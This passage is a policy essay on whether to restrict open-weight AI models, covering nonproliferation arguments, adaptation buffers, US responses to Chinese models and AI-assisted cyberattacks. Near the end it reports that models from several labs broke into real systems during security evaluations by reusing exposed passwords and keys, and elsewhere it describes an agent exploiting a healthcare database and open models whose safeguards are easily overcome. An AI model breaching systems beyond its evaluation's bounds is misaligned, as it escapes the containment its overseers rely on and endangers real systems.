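4. Developers depend on a few things that governments and companies can guard, mainly advanced chips and the weights of the leading models.

The second premise is a matter of arithmetic. If each of $n$ holders independently has a one in 10,000 chance of misusing the capability in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is

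$$1-(1-0.0001)^n$$

For ten holders that is 0.1%, and for 10,000 holders it is 63%.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out a version of this position in late July. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has and use them for conquest or repression. Open weights have little to do with this, since the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret for the Chinese army. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights are riskier in this respect, because it is very difficult to add safeguards to them or monitor their use.

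Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejects a ban on Chinese open-weight models, arguing that legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning an attack.

The most serious objection is to the fourth premise. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether limiting access to one company's model controls the capability or only determines who can use it easily. If anyone can download a similar model a few months later, the limit mostly inconveniences people who obey it.

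Supporters of restriction can reply that chips, unlike weights, can't be copied, so chip controls still slow down the next model. But Amodei concedes that Chinese companies partly get around these controls by distilling American models, and that smuggling is rampant. Restriction therefore depends on several controls working at once. Even then, it may gain only months, which help little unless somebody uses them to prepare.

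### Using the time before a capability spreads

In a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Because the cost of matching a capability keeps falling, trying to keep it scarce forever would require ever more intrusive controls. But society can treat the first appearance as a warning and use the buffer to prepare.

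Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something similar in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They want governments to invest in resilience, partly because a policy that relies on restricting AI to a few actors can fail badly if even one of them makes a mistake.

One such interval seems to have just begun. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported on 1 December that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute has built, a simulated network with no planted flaw. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organizations to expose less to the internet and to install security fixes within hours. Open-weight models have recently been four to seven months behind in hacking. If that gap holds, anyone might be able to download a model this capable between April and July 2027.

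Companies can also give defenders a head start. Anthropic first offered its Mythos model to a few partners, through Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. OpenAI has a similar program, Daybreak. In July the White House set up a clearinghouse with industry to deal with vulnerabilities. The White House had also begun to dictate who gets early access to new models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), though an official denied that it approves releases.

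But some defenses take longer to build than the buffer lasts. Amodei gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defense takes years even in the best case. A few months' warning would be almost useless.

One answer is to start preparing before the warning comes. Better ventilation and faster vaccine production help against any virus, whoever designed it, so they are worth funding before anyone has seen a dangerous model. This is reasonable, but governments find it hard to fund defenses against something that hasn't happened. Someone who favors preparation in general could also make an exception for biology and support restriction there.

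### Wide access as protection

On 24 July more than 200 companies and other organizations published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories include Nvidia, Google, Meta, Amazon, Hugging Face and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. Their argument has four main parts:

- When anyone can examine a model, more people find its weaknesses and develop safeguards.
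- When many organizations can build on advanced models, competition lowers prices and spreads the benefits.
- Customers who hold the weights don't depend on one supplier.
- Defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use.

The letter admits that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are difficult to trace. It argues that closed models aren't safe either, because intruders can breach them, they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and each is a single point of failure if a country relies on only a few. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) likewise argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure.

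The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which runs most of the internet. When someone finds a flaw in open-source software, the maintainers publish a fix, and users install it because they want to be safe. The developer of a model found to help with attacks can also publish a safer version, but attackers will keep the old one. Scrutiny of open weights therefore works much better against accidents than against deliberate misuse.

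Amodei makes a related objection. He agrees with the letter about access and competition, but thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. He wants tests before release to settle the question. The signatories could reply that attackers will get capable models anyway, so a rule that deprives defenders of them makes things worse. This reply is good if the attackers' models already exist, but weaker if the release would be the first of its kind.

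The argument from independence also has a problem. Kyle Chan of Brookings points out in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the best open models are very often the best Chinese models. An American company that switches from OpenAI or Anthropic to one of these models then depends on Moonshot or Alibaba to publish better ones, and on the Chinese government to allow it.

Some proposals combine the two approaches or fall between them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends "responsible openness", combined with technical safeguards and efforts to prepare society. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring every model, wherever it comes from, to pass safety tests before entering the American market.

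### Washington after Kimi K3

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day K3 had replaced Claude Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard that ranks models on coding websites, the first Chinese model to do so.

Four days after the release, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration were again trying to drive Chinese models out of American companies. In 2025 officials had considered four ways to do it:

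- putting Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would effectively cut off American access without a license
- an official warning about Chinese AI companies, to discourage American businesses from using their models
- an executive order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- rules based on the Commerce Department's powers to protect supply chains

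Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation had stopped all four, but some of those colleagues had since left.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable through covert distillation, but also called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), officials were distinguishing ordinary distillation from large operations that use fraudulent accounts or evade access controls.

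Fedasiuk defends this distinction in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026), published by War on the Rocks. He argues that a ban on distillation itself would be unenforceable because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data, so he would punish the fraud instead. He expects this to slow Chinese progress but not stop it, since companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot do serious research of their own.

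Senior officials went on to discuss sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarizes *New York Times* reporting, executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta campaigned against such measures. The administration shelved the measures for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive.

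According to the same account, OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's signature on the open letter and Amodei's statement that Anthropic never advocated a ban on open weights. The companies may have wanted narrower restrictions, or the accounts may conflict. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money. Both sides had money at stake, since OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open one.

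A ban would also have been hard to enforce. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* called enforcement nearly impossible, because anyone can download the weights. Officials could still have stopped large cloud companies from offering the models, but that would have affected many ordinary customers and few criminals.

On 4 August the White House showed AI companies a voluntary framework for testing models before release. It leaves out open-weight models. According to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, the framework covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, though officials could extend it to open models that make a breakthrough.

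In one respect this is backwards, because testing before release matters most for models that nobody can withdraw afterwards. But a voluntary American scheme would hardly have bound Moonshot anyway, and officials may have judged that testing only American open models would help their Chinese competitors.

By mid-October the government had neither put the Chinese companies on the Entity List over distillation nor issued a comprehensive policy on it, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Members of Congress had proposed narrower restrictions. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. A section of the Senate's defense bill would apply to the Defense Department and cover models "substantially derived" from Chinese ones by fine-tuning, distillation,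 quantization or merging. Neither proposal had become law when Zhou wrote.

The Senate's wording accounts for models being built from earlier ones, but it would be hard to apply. For instance, it is unclear whether some early training data from Kimi makes Thinking Machines' Inkling "substantially" derived from a Chinese model.

The executive branch has since acted to restrict access to chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes a Commerce Department rule, issued on 16 November, that tightens controls on sales to foreign data centers and covers some remote access to computing power. A week later, the department moved to put Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six others on the Entity List. It cited a significant risk that the companies would divert advanced chips but did not state that they had done so, according to Bot Mutiny's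 *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

The Chinese government may end up doing more to limit Chinese open weights than the US government has. In early July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, possibly by barring public release. According to CNAS, the government announced draft export controls in October that suggested it was retreating from its long support for open weights. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

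### Attacks with cheap open models

In late November the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that use AI. Attackers had combined automated frameworks, originally meant for testing an organization's own security, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The damage ranged from outages to intruders gaining control of systems.

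An attack in Argentina shows how little skill this can take. The attacker told an agent to find a way into a healthcare organization, without explaining how to look for one. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send commands to a database. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said that many groups do well enough with older open models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. (CrowdStrike also signed the letter in favor of open weights.)

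Supporters of restriction can point out that open models are among the tools the NCSC names and that nobody can withdraw them now. But if older models are enough for attackers, a ban on new ones in July would not have prevented these attacks. The resellers are a separate problem, since they offer illicit access to models that run on a company's servers. Because the NCSC mentions both sources together, its statement doesn't show how much of the rise would have happened without open weights.

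The NCSC's advice supports the case for preparation. The attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and the agency thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. The attacks are also noisy, so they are easy to detect, although the agency warns that future tools may be stealthier (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). But the victims had often had years to fix these weaknesses, and an adaptation buffer doesn't help an organization that leaves its systems unchanged.

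Defenders of openness can cite the NCSC's observation that the tools inside these frameworks give a typical attacker nothing that was previously out of reach. Attacks have instead become faster, more persistent and cheaper. That is some comfort about the worst scenarios, but cheaper attacks can do great damage because there are more of them.

### Where the sides part

Much of the disagreement is about facts that people could in principle measure, such as how long the lag is. K3 looked close to the frontier on general benchmarks, but in July British and American government testers jointly found that its hacking abilities were significantly below those of other frontier models. General benchmarks may therefore be of little use for predicting how soon a particular danger will spread.

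How much any policy can lengthen the lag is also uncertain. Amodei thinks distillation brings Chinese companies to within a few months of the frontier, while Fedasiuk attributes more of their progress to their own engineering. The coming year may help settle this. According to Zhou, Anthropic said in October that new defenses had reduced how much of its models' reasoning others could extract by 90% to 99%. If Amodei is right and other companies adopt similar defenses, the lag should grow noticeably in 2027, unless followers find another way to copy. If the lag stays the same, distillation probably mattered less than he believes.

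How much a longer lag would help depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose they fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every $h$ months, and attackers get the new capability after $L$ months. The share still vulnerable at that point is

$$2^{-L/h}$$

| Time to fix half of the vulnerable systems | Still vulnerable after a 4-month lag | After an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 25% | 6% |
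| 8 months | 71% | 50% |
| 24 months | 89% | 79% |

Only the ratio of $L$ to $h$ matters here, so fixing systems twice as fast has the same effect as doubling the lag. If a defense takes years, as Amodei fears in biology, adding a few months to the lag makes little difference, and only a much longer delay would help.

Evidence on how fast defenders can respond is mixed. Software makers have issued fixes at record rates, but Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacking agent gets immediate feedback on whether it got in, while a defending agent often has no clear sign of success. The defending agent also works on live systems, where a bad fix can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. People therefore have to check its work, which takes time. Johnson mentions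 recent outages in the United States that seem to result partly from the rush to patch flaws found with AI. Some security companies are already turning away clients because they can't keep up with the attacks (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*), though others in the industry disagree that capacity is a problem.

It is hardest to measure whether the leading companies would use a longer lead well. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Amodei replies that he has never aimed to protect American AI companies from competition, and that he is more afraid of what an authoritarian state would do with the lead.

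The companies' recent record offers evidence for both sides. Anthropic and OpenAI gave some defenders early access to their best hacking models. But over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security evaluations, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. A longer lead would leave the most capable models with companies that have had trouble containing them, though publishing the weights would remove containment altogether.

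It also matters who the leaders help. Large software companies can join a program like Project Glasswing and fix products that millions of people use. But a hospital with an old database and no security staff benefits only if those fixes reach it and somebody installs them.
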